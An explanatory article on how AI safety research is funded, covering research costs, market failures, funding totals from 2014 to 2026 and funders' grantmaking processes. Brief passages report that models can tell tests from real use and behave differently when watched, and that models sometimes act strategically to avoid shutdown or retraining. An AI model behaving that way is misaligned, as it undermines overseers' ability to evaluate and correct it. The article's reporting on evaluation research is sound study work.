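# How AI safety research is funded, justified and sustained

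## What AI safety research is and why it needs outside money

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers try to make AI models pursue what their developers and users intend, and to work out what happens inside them. They also test what the models can do before release and try to secure them against attack and misuse. Philanthropists, governments and the AI companies themselves pay for the work.

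Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for the broadest definition, which covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias and breaches of privacy. They also show that many researchers and organisations use a narrower definition in practice, centred on catastrophic harm from future systems. The choice of definition affects any estimate of the field's funding. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by their keywords and found 2,874 on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both, so including the ethics-only papers nearly doubles the count.

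Even leaving out ethics research, the field is more ordinary than its reputation suggests. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, and the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data that makes a model fail. The sample probably leans towards conventional engineering, because the search stopped in November 2023 and left out most preprints and the online forums where some safety researchers discuss their work.

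### The work and what it costs

Alignment research aims to make a system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people say which of a model's answers they prefer and further training makes such answers more likely. It works because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. That advantage disappears once a model knows more than its judges. One proposed remedy is debate, in which a second system, often a copy of the first, attacks the first one's answer and a person decides whether the answer holds up. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe testing such schemes on a subject where the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert, who then marks the result. A project like this needs researchers' salaries, supervisors' and experts' time, computing time for training, and a model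 the researchers have permission to retrain.

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a trained model. A hiring model, for example, could pass every test for fairness but reach some of its decisions through a hidden stand-in for race. Tests of its answers may never reveal this, so interpretability researchers examine the intermediate computations and try to reconstruct the procedure the model follows. This requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers who rent a commercial model over the internet normally don't get. Outsiders must therefore study models whose makers publish them in full, or whatever a company agrees to show them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence, companies may also hold internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, and independent researchers often lack the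 computing power, money and infrastructure to study training methods as well as company staff can.

Evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, has the best-documented costs. At the cheap end, *Risky-Bench* (2026) estimates that running seven AI agents through roughly 1,000 simulated tasks each costs about $1,500. The paper's own token counts and prices give a total closer to $2,400, so the estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude. The experiments for *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing several AI agents working together, cost $7,973.81, including runs left out of the final paper. That is about a month's gross pay for someone earning $100,000 a year.

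Better evidence can cost far more. Models can often tell a test from real use, and a model that knows it is being tested may behave differently. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used extra computing power to make tests more realistic. One model, the auditor, invents a scenario and simulates the surroundings in which the target model acts. Before each move, the auditor drafts four versions, revises each twice using criticism from a copy of the target, and continues with the one that looks most like real use. The researchers then showed the target one audit and one genuine transcript and asked which was more realistic. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit 10% of the time before the change and 26% after it, while the company's Opus 4.8 went only from 2% to 7%. A 30-turn audit with the extra drafting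 cost about as much as an ordinary audit of 235 turns.

Some AI safety projects spend more on human labor than on computing. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) tests how chatbots handle mental-health conversations. The project's main cost was 218 hours of human evaluation, although it also made about 125,000 automated calls to models.

Theoretical work is the cheapest to equip. A typical question is whether a system built to maximise some fixed goal would let people correct it or switch it off, and a researcher can make progress on that with little beyond a salary. But salaries are substantial, and employing people brings other costs. Tax returns from two American nonprofits show total spending of 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known mainly for theory, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which runs experiments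 on models. At those ratios, a researcher paid $150,000 costs about $240,000 to $500,000 a year.

### Why the market supplies too little

Economists call a good excludable if its owner can keep non-payers from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. An oil reserve is both. Ocean fish are rivalrous, but it is hard to keep people from catching them. A satellite network is excludable but not rivalrous. A stable climate is neither, which makes it a public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, use these examples to ask whether safe AI is also a public good. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) argues that it is, because nobody has to pay to benefit when a system operates safely, and any number of people can benefit.

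When a private company pays for such a good, some of the benefit goes to people who never buy anything from it. If an AI system makes it easy to produce fake intimate images, the people in the images bear the harm, and a developer that prevents it cannot charge them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that, in general, harms and benefits to non-customers do not produce matching costs and benefits for the company. A company also has less reason to invest in safety that its customers cannot judge.

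Competitors get another part of the benefit. Once someone publishes a safety method, rivals can use it without repeating the research, so each has a reason to free ride by waiting for another to go first.

An example with invented numbers shows why developers may not fund safety research when much of the benefit goes to their competitors and the public. Suppose a method for catching dangerous behaviour before release costs $10 million to develop. It would save each of five developers $4 million in accidents and lawsuits, and spare the public $30 million of harm. The total benefit is $50 million, yet no developer acting alone will pay $10 million to gain $4 million. The five could each contribute $2 million and come out ahead, provided none of them held out in the hope that the others would pay. If the method cost $25 million instead, even pooling would fail, because the five together would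 gain only $20 million, although the total benefit would still be twice the cost.

An outside funder need not pay the full cost of a project. In the $10 million version, a grant of a little over $6 million is enough to make the project worthwhile for a single developer. But if that developer stood to gain $12 million from the project, it would have gone ahead anyway and the grant would have made no difference. Funders therefore need to judge what companies will do without outside money. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) attempts to assess this, and lists further questions that a government or philanthropist should ask, such as whether the research is promising, whether it could do harm, and whether the institution is well placed to do or fund it.

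The shortfall is probably worst in exploratory work. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that companies have extensively refined RLHF and its descendants on their own. They have less reason to develop systems with formally verifiable safety guarantees, which may need scientific breakthroughs with large upfront costs and results that others can copy. Some caution is warranted because Trout works for an AI insurance company and proposes compulsory insurance as part of the answer. But Trout also acknowledges that insurers would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI, and calls public grants essential.

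Against all this, companies do make money from products that behave. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works through a model in which one AI provider sells access to several competing firms. Think of travel agencies with a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will spend money on safety training or pay the provider to do it. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

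*c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*

where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the penalty for imperfect training, and *β* sets how quickly that penalty shrinks as data accumulates.

In this model, competition generally drives the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider may well invest less than that, because its safety work helps every customer but it keeps only the share of the gain, *φ*, that it can win when bargaining over fees. Under subscription pricing, and as long as customers still do some safety training themselves, the provider's investment is *φ*^(1/(1−*ρ*)) times the level that would be best for the industry, where *ρ* measures how well the provider's general safety data carries over to a customer's particular task. If *φ* and *ρ* are both one half, the provider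 invests a quarter of that level.

So the objection is strong for everyday faults, where a firm loses customers or pays fines, but much weaker for the harms that most worry philanthropic funders. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks. A firm also cannot pay out more than it owns, as Trout points out, so it does not account for the full cost of the worst outcomes when it makes decisions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) grants that there may be some profit motive for safe AI but argues that fierce competition can distort it.

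Some safety work also makes models more capable, a complication that Blomquist and colleagues call entanglement. This gives companies a commercial reason to fund such work, but it also gives donors worried about the pace of AI a reason to hesitate.

The size of the shortfall remains unclear. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and relied on economic theory and evidence from other industries. Tsoy's paper adds more theory. The public-good argument is a good reason to expect too little safety research, particularly exploratory research, but funders can't use it to work out how much more to fund.

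### Who pays, and in what form

Philanthropic funding comes mostly from a few large funders who give away private wealth. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Governments pay through research councils and their own bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which also does research itself. AI companies employ safety teams and sometimes fund outsiders. A single project can involve several of these sources. Ahlqvist and colleagues, who worked on making audits more realistic, came from the UK institute, Anthropic, a nonprofit fellowship organisation and a visiting researcher programme, among others. Some people doubt that company money buys much safety. Dai, a critic quoted in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), argues that financial incentives often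 turn alignment work into "product development in disguise".

A project grant pays for a specified piece of work. An organisation can spend general support as it sees fit, on rent and managers as well as research. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI, an open-source research group, $2.6 million for interpretability research, and gave Epoch, which tracks trends in AI, $6.9 million in general support. Under a contract, the payer buys something specific, such as a test of a new model by a given date. A company funds its own safety research from its budget, and managers who assign staff and computing time to safety can later reassign them.

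Some donors give computing credits or company shares instead of cash. Credits let researchers run models for free, which helps a lot with expensive evaluations, but they can't pay salaries. A charity that receives shares can spend only the money it gets from selling them. If the shares are in an AI company, the budget for safety research may therefore depend partly on how investors value the industry being studied.

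Researcher-led priorities are problems that researchers choose for their scientific interest or long-run importance. For example, researchers can study whether a goal-directed system would accept correction even if no customer is waiting for the answer. Deployment-oriented priorities are problems that matter because people who build, use or regulate current AI systems need them solved. A regulator might need a reliable test for a model already on sale, for example.

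Company money does not automatically go to the problems that users have. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes corporate research as concentrating on alignment and testing before release, with less attention to problems such as bias that matter once a system is in use. It also says that universities should, in principle, take on work too speculative or too long-term to appeal to shareholders.

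## How much is spent and how the total has grown

In 2014 the whole AI safety field spent an estimated $1.75 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a grantmaking platform, lists thirteen funders whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion. The field has clearly grown enormously, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers what organisations spent, while the second is mostly what philanthropists plan to give and excludes governments and company budgets.

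### Early donors and the first estimates

In the 2000s, the field consisted almost entirely of one organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which started in 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It depended on donations from individuals, including the investor Peter Thiel, who seems to have stopped funding AI safety in 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

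*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017) was an early attempt to estimate spending across the whole field. The estimate covers organisations that explicitly worked on reducing existential risk from superintelligent machines. They spent $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme.

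In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that passed money on to researchers as grants. It was the best-known gift of the period and three times what the field spent that year, but it barely affects Farquhar's total for 2015. Universities take months to process a grant, so Farquhar assumed that the institute's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Farquhar's totals therefore grow steadily, whereas counting the gift in the year it was announced would produce a spike in 2015.

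Some of the growth came from higher spending per researcher. Farquhar estimated that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing, and noted that several key people had moved from nonprofits and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would count for roughly ten times as much spending in these figures without necessarily doing more research.

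Later accounts put the field's 2017 spending at about $9 million. Their source is Farquhar, who published in February of that year, so the number is a forecast, and Farquhar called the 2017 data "a very loose guess". Farquhar's own total was higher, at $10.5 million. It seems to include $1 million that Farquhar assumed for the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran rationality training. Leaving that out gives $9.5 million, which may explain the lower figure in later accounts.

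Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and greatly increased its giving from then on. The next widely quoted estimate, about $40 million for 2019, is based on Open Philanthropy's grants database. It was published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) describes its estimates, made in early 2020, as extremely rough. They cover only the movement's own money, while Farquhar had tried to include company researchers, so the increase from roughly $10 million in 2017 to $40 million in 2019 combines real growth with a change of method. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million, a range that shows how uncertain the total still was.

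Cryptocurrency made funding erratic in the following years. MIRI had already received gifts from newly rich cryptocurrency holders in 2017. In 2021 it received $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million the same year, about twice the total of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in one later count ($336 million). It is doubtful that the donation belongs in a chart of AI safety funding, because receiving money isn't the same as spending it on research. The FTX Future Fund granted an estimated $32 million for AI safety in 2022, before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

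### The 2023 overview and its estimate for companies

A 2023 overview, updated in January 2025, gives a fuller picture, based on grant databases and some rough estimates. It counts work on risks from advanced AI and leaves out fairness, privacy and disinformation. For 2023 it lists $46 million from Open Philanthropy and about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It also lists about $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants.

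Governments also began to contribute noticeable sums in 2023. In April the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, $5 million of which came from Open Philanthropy. The overview counts $10 million of the American programme in 2023, plus about $1 million for other academic work. Its range for academia runs from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much research from outside the effective altruism community is included.

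The author had no published safety budgets for companies, so he or she estimated what each company's safety team would cost to run as a nonprofit. The method multiplies a guess at the number of safety staff by a guess at the median salary, then doubles the result as a rule of thumb to cover benefits, office space, travel and computing. Doubling is a compromise between the ratios of total spending to wages at MIRI (1.6) and Redwood Research (3.3).

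| Company | All employees | Safety staff (guess) | Yearly cost per person | Cost at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1,722 | 5–20 | $400,000 | $5.0M |
| OpenAI | 1,268 | 5–20 | $600,000 | $7.5M |
| Anthropic | 164 | 10–40 | $600,000 | $15.0M |
| Conjecture, a start-up | 21 | 5–15 | $300,000 | $3.0M |

The figures in the last column are simple products and add up to $30.5 million. The overview's figure is $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, because its author used a tool that repeatedly draws values from each range and adds up the results. About half of the $30.5 million comes from Anthropic, which had by far the fewest employees of the three large developers.

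The total depends most on the guesses about team size. It is $12.5 million with the smallest teams in the table and $48.5 million with the largest. The multiplier also matters, since applying MIRI's ratio to the middle of each staffing range gives about $27 million, while Redwood's gives about $55 million. The author thought $32 million was probably too low because a company like OpenAI likely spends far more on computing than a nonprofit does. That is plausible, since the method does not directly measure what a company spends on computing.

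The main items in the overview, plus a couple of million dollars from smaller donors, add up to about $125 million for 2023. This total excludes the British taskforce and two $10 million funds that AI companies announced late in the year and could hardly have paid out by December.

### The rise of 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In 2019, Open Philanthropy's goal was to give "well over $100 million" across AI, biosecurity, criminal justice, farm animal welfare, scientific research and effective altruism combined.

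The 2023 figure of $46 million and the 2024 figure of $168 million are not directly comparable, so they don't show that giving more than tripled in a year. An outsider calculated the first by searching a public database for AI safety grants, while the second is the funder's own count and has a different scope. The figures from 2024 onwards come from one source and cover the same kinds of work, so the doubling in 2025 and the near-tripling in 2026 are more trustworthy, although the 2026 figure is still a projection.

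AI's share of the funder's budget is also much larger than it was. According to the overview, AI safety had received about 12% of everything Open Philanthropy had given. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, which would put AI's share at around half.

The table shows the other twelve funders in Manifund's bulletin, as of 1 November 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, so the last column gives the basis for each 2026 number.

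| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What the funder is, and the basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI; Manifund's estimate from its announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Adviser to major donors; an aim stated in hiring material it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Swiss nonprofit; "up to" this amount, across all its focus areas |
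| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | Pooled fund based in the UK and Sweden; a target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Runs grant rounds for Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz; main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | New shared grant round for several donors; expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps; private communications |
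| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt; an estimate, as most awards are unannounced |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Training organisation that now makes small grants; projected from its running totals |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about $10M | German fund; €50M spread over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Open grantmaking platform; projected from January to October |
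| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund; an estimate, and it is still raising money |

Adding Coefficient's $409 million for 2025 and $1 billion for 2026 brings the totals to about $566 million and $1.852 billion. Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%, though its true 2025 share was a little lower because two funders have no figure for that year. Coefficient accounts for a little under half of the increase between the two years, and the OpenAI Foundation for about a fifth. The Foundation's contribution is the least certain because, by 1 November, it hadn't published a list of the AI grants it described in June.

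Manifund also mentions funders that it leaves out of the table. The largest is Nvidia, which in October 2026 committed computing to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia valued this computing at $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. The Future of Life Institute made eight grants in 2025 worth $7.08 million in total, little more than 1% of the donation it received in 2021.

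### Why the totals disagree

Much of the disagreement is about scope, and one funder in one year is enough to show how large it can be. Coefficient's Technical AI Safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from a research fellowship programme. Coefficient's own total for 2025, which adds security and field-building, is $351 million. Manifund's total comes from the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities:

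$324.3 million + $85.0 million = $409.3 million

An earlier edition of the bulletin rounded its count to $400 million. Coefficient's 2025 spending on AI safety can correctly be given as $150 million, $351 million or $409 million.

Totals for broad categories don't always include all the money counted in narrower ones. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund covers governance and policy as well as technical work, yet its published grants come to $27 million less than Coefficient's own total for technical safety, security and field-building, so some of that money must have come from another fund or be missing from the public list. The lists also change after publication. Over two weeks in September 2026, the 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because Coefficient moved grants to other dates or categories.

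The $1 billion figure for 2026 has the same problem. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, published in May, Muehlhauser (2026) expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, plus more from other funders that Coefficient Giving advises. The figure on a Coefficient job page is around $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together. In the September update, it is over $1 billion for AI alone, with another $150 million already committed to biosecurity.

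Spending of at least $1.15 billion on AI and biosecurity is hard to reconcile with the $2 billion total for all causes. The Next Web (2026) reports that about half of the $2 billion goes to global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which leaves about $1 billion for everything else, including farm animal welfare. The simplest explanation is that the $2 billion was a round number that Coefficient's spending has since exceeded, but advised donors or multi-year grants could also be counted differently in the two totals.

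A funder usually counts a grant in full in the year it approves it. In 2026 Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Together these add more than $138 million to the year's commitments, but if the money goes out evenly, the two organisations receive about $58 million in the first twelve months. Recorded commitments would then fall steeply the following year even though both organisations were receiving as much as before. If the average grant in 2026 ran for two years, $1 billion in commitments would mean about $500 million in payments in the first year, plus whatever was still due on older grants.

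Publication delays can make funding appear to have collapsed in the most recent year. By mid-October 2026, the two public lists showed $287 million for the year so far ($240.6 million and $46.3 million). Coefficient had committed more than that in August alone, but someone relying on the lists would conclude that its AI funding was falling. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) made the same complaint about a wider set of funders and judged the 2025 figures too sensitive to reporting dates to support any opinion about the trend.

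When one funder gives to another, the same money can be counted twice. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, so the two rows, $15 million and $6 million, add up to $21 million when the real total is closer to $19 million. Moskovitz contributes $29 million to the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and it isn't clear whether Coefficient's total includes that money. He also pledged up to $10 million to Lightcone Commons. Coefficient has given a large grant to BlueDot Impact, which makes grants of its own. Even if all of this money appears twice in the 2026 total, the excess is about $53 million, or 3%, so Manifund's view that double counting doesn't change the overall picture seems right for these cases. Double counting is harder to check when funders advise other donors, as Longview and Coefficient both do, because two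 organisations could each count the same gift.

The bulletin has no figure for what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. No adjustment can fill this gap, and the 2023 estimate is too old to extend to 2026. Company money is also mixed with philanthropic money. Leading developers set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million, including contributions from philanthropic partners, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Part of the fund could therefore be counted as either company or philanthropic spending.

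Trace, the most comprehensive database of AI safety funding, relies partly on guesswork. Manifund launched it in August 2026, and it covers $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants. Manifund (2026) warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels, sometimes wrongly, and that Manifund uses its own best guesses for funders that don't report. Trace lists $25 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026, while the bulletin lists $40 million, although Manifund publishes both.

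### Comparison with spending on AI development

Safety spending has always been tiny compared with investment in AI. AI Impacts, the research group that republished Farquhar's estimate, used provisional data to put equity deals in AI start-ups at about $5 billion in 2016, or roughly $760 for every dollar of safety spending Farquhar counted. Start-up deals were growing by around 50% a year, while safety spending doubled between 2015 and 2016, so the ratio between them was falling even though the gap in dollars was growing.

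The ratio is only a rough guide. A start-up may spend its investors' money on sales staff and rent, or keep it in the bank, and many AI start-ups never train a large model. The $5 billion also leaves out research that established companies such as Google paid for themselves.

In 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, about 80 times the $125 million from the overview. The fall in the ratio from 760 to 80 doesn't mean that safety funding was catching up, because the later comparison includes only one deal. All the giving that Manifund expects in 2026 is less than a fifth of Microsoft's 2023 commitment.

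Staff numbers allow a closer comparison because safety staff and total staff are measured in the same unit. By the overview's guesses, safety researchers made up between 0.3% and 1.2% of employees at Google DeepMind, 0.4% to 1.6% at OpenAI and 6% to 24% at Anthropic. The employee totals include people in sales and administration, so the share among researchers was higher. The shares also depend on who counts as a safety researcher, which is especially hard to decide for people working on methods like RLHF that make a model both safer and easier to sell.

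These ratios don't show how much funding would be enough. In an appeal for new donors, Coefficient Giving argues that the total is still too low, and that it can typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Part of that claimed advantage comes from outside donors' freedom to support groups that Good Ventures is poorly placed to fund, so it is only partly evidence that the field as a whole is short of money.

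## How philanthropic funders decide what to support

Philanthropists usually justify funding AI safety research by arguing that the possible loss is enormous, that few people are working to prevent it, and that more work might help. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) is a typical example. The funder wanted to prepare for AI systems that could do most knowledge workers' tasks within a few years, and worried that such systems might develop goals nobody had given them. It thought the reasons to expect this were plausible but not conclusive. One was that models sometimes act strategically to avoid being switched off or retrained.

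The hope that research will help comes from what researchers can do with today's models, such as searching for a model's worst behaviour, or deliberately producing a deceptive model in the lab and learning how to catch it. Open Philanthropy was less confident that research would help with systems far beyond human ability, because many current techniques work only if the AI can't outwit its supervisors. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* describes the field as neglected, with no significant project behind most of the activities that would improve the outcome.

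### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists often combine these arguments in a formula, which 80,000 Hours helped to popularise. The value of an extra dollar is the product of three ratios:

(good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

The good done per extra dollar is the product of three ratios. Importance, or scale, is the good done by solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that 1% more resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases the field's resources, so it is higher in a small field. The formula is true by definition because the intermediate terms cancel. It is useful only if the three ratios are easier to estimate than their product.

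Here is an example with invented probabilities. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, an expected loss of 400 million lives. Removing 1% of that danger saves 4 million lives in expectation. Suppose also that 1% more spending removes 0.01% of the danger. The field received about $125 million in 2023, so an extra $1 million was a 0.8% increase, and its value was

4,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 32,000 expected lives

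or about $31 a life. If a health charity could save a life for $5,000, a donor would do 160 times as much good by funding AI safety.

Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of catastrophe or how far research reduces it. The table shows how the cost per life changes with those two guesses and with total funding, which was $125 million in 2023. Funders were expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. The two totals differ in scope, but that explains little of the growth.

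| Chance of catastrophe | Danger removed by 1% more spending | Cost per expected life at $125M a year | Cost per expected life at $1.85B a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% | $1.56 | $23 |
| 5% | 0.01% | $31 | $463 |
| 0.5% | 0.001% | $3,125 | $46,250 |

Switching from the guesses in the top row to those in the bottom row changes the answer by a factor of 2,000, far more than the fifteenfold growth in funding does. But that growth reverses the choice for a sceptic who accepts the bottom row. In 2023, even that person would have preferred AI safety to the $5,000 health charity. By 2026, they should prefer the health charity by a wide margin.

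A donor who can't choose between the rows might give each a one-third chance of being right, which works out at about $66 a life at the 2026 level of funding. But 95% of the expected benefit comes from the top row, so a donor who treats this figure as a compromise is in practice betting on the most optimistic guesses.

The calculation also assumes that tractability stayed the same as funding grew. Tractability may have fallen, if early researchers took the easiest problems, or risen, if better AI tools now make research faster. It could be negative for work that also makes models more capable. If the unpublished safety budgets of AI companies count as resources, the field is less neglected than it appears from philanthropic totals.

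Donors must also decide what counts as good, and the same three-part framework can support quite different grants depending on what they decide. The example counted only people alive today, so a donor who also cares about future generations would get a far larger number. Forethought's *Supplement* uses the framework but treats the value of the future as the chance of surviving this century multiplied by how well things go if humanity survives. On that basis, the research group argues that improving a future in which humanity survives deserves about as much priority as making survival more likely.

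### Hits-based giving

The formula compares whole problems and doesn't help much in choosing between two research proposals. For that, many AI safety funders rely on hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes, much as venture capitalists do. Open Philanthropy popularised the term in 2016.

Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $1 million. Each has a 10% chance of producing $30 million of benefit and otherwise produces nothing. The expected benefit is $30 million, twice what the funder would get from ten safe projects that each return $1.5 million. But there is a 35% chance that all ten fail.

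This makes it hard to tell a bad funder from an unlucky one, and a funder can excuse almost any failure as a result of its ambition. Venture capitalists find out how they did when they sell their shares, but AI safety funders may never find out. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for would-be founders describes the goal, avoiding a catastrophe, as nearly impossible to measure.

Defenders of the approach can reply that people should judge the whole portfolio, using results that appear long before any catastrophe would, such as software that other researchers adopt. A funder who makes 50 grants like those in the example has only a 0.5% chance of no successes, so bad luck would no longer be a good explanation for having none. This is a decent reply as long as the funder decides in advance what would count as a success. Otherwise, it can find some kind of success in almost any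 grant afterward.

### From first contact to payment

Coefficient Giving usually looks for grantees itself. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps as of April 2026, around the time the funder was speeding them up.

A grant investigator identifies a promising person or organisation and arranges a conversation. If still interested, the investigator writes a short note to a manager or another senior colleague to find out whether the idea has support before the applicant spends time on detailed documents. Some of Coefficient's funds use this note only for large or complex grants, and investigators often skip it for renewals.

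The investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. The investigator asks what the applicant wants to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and how the applicant would use grants of different sizes. The last answer helps the investigator see what the final $100,000 would buy, which can be much less than the average $100,000.

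If the case still looks strong, the investigator sends a fuller write-up to their manager and senior leadership, who often decide within two weeks. Investigators must tell the approvers about any conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving's legal team can recommend bringing in an independent reviewer or having the investigator withdraw, depending on how serious the conflict is.

Coefficient then formally recommends the grant to an outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which does the legal checks and makes the final decision. More than 99.5% of grants that reach this point receive funding, so Coefficient has effectively made the choice by then. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and individuals, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad.

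After making a grant, Coefficient doesn't ask for written reports by default, although the law requires them for some grants. The investigator typically checks in about every six months, by phone or with a form. A renewal needs a new investigation, which focuses on what the grantee has done with the money so far.

Some senior staff at Coefficient Giving can also recommend grants from a small discretionary pool without the standard approval. The funder's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes this process as substantially shorter.

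### The 2025 call for proposals

Researchers whom nobody at a funder has heard of can't rely on an investigator contacting them, but they can respond to a request for proposals. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on technical safety research through one such request, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough.

The funder named 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites and warned that three others would face a high bar. It admitted that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and wasn't an objective ranking of the most important problems.

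Applicants to Open Philanthropy began with a 300-word expression of interest and could expect an answer within two weeks. Those who passed sent a research plan and a budget. Small grants usually required only these and a short video call, while larger ones needed more discussion. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of the application.

Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. The money could pay for computing, a project of six months to two years, a professor's new lab, or a new organisation. The short first step made it easy to apply, which mattered because the funder was also trying to learn how many people wanted money for this kind of work. Applicants didn't need to be sure they would accept a grant.

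### Faster decisions and larger grants in 2026

In 2026 Coefficient Giving simplified its grant approvals, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. It also shortened investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants it considers clearly good enough to fund.

One funder gives two main reasons for making grants now. Its leaders think transformative AI could arrive within a few years, so research that starts late may finish too late to be useful. They also expect many new donors, and grants made now can give organisations time to hire and plan so that they use later donations well. The second reason holds even if AI develops slowly, but it depends on the new donors actually giving.

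Funders also have too few people to make the grants. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that only a tiny number of advisers could find and check the opportunities. A grantmaker can handle more money by making more grants or larger ones, and Coefficient is doing both. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, came in 2026.

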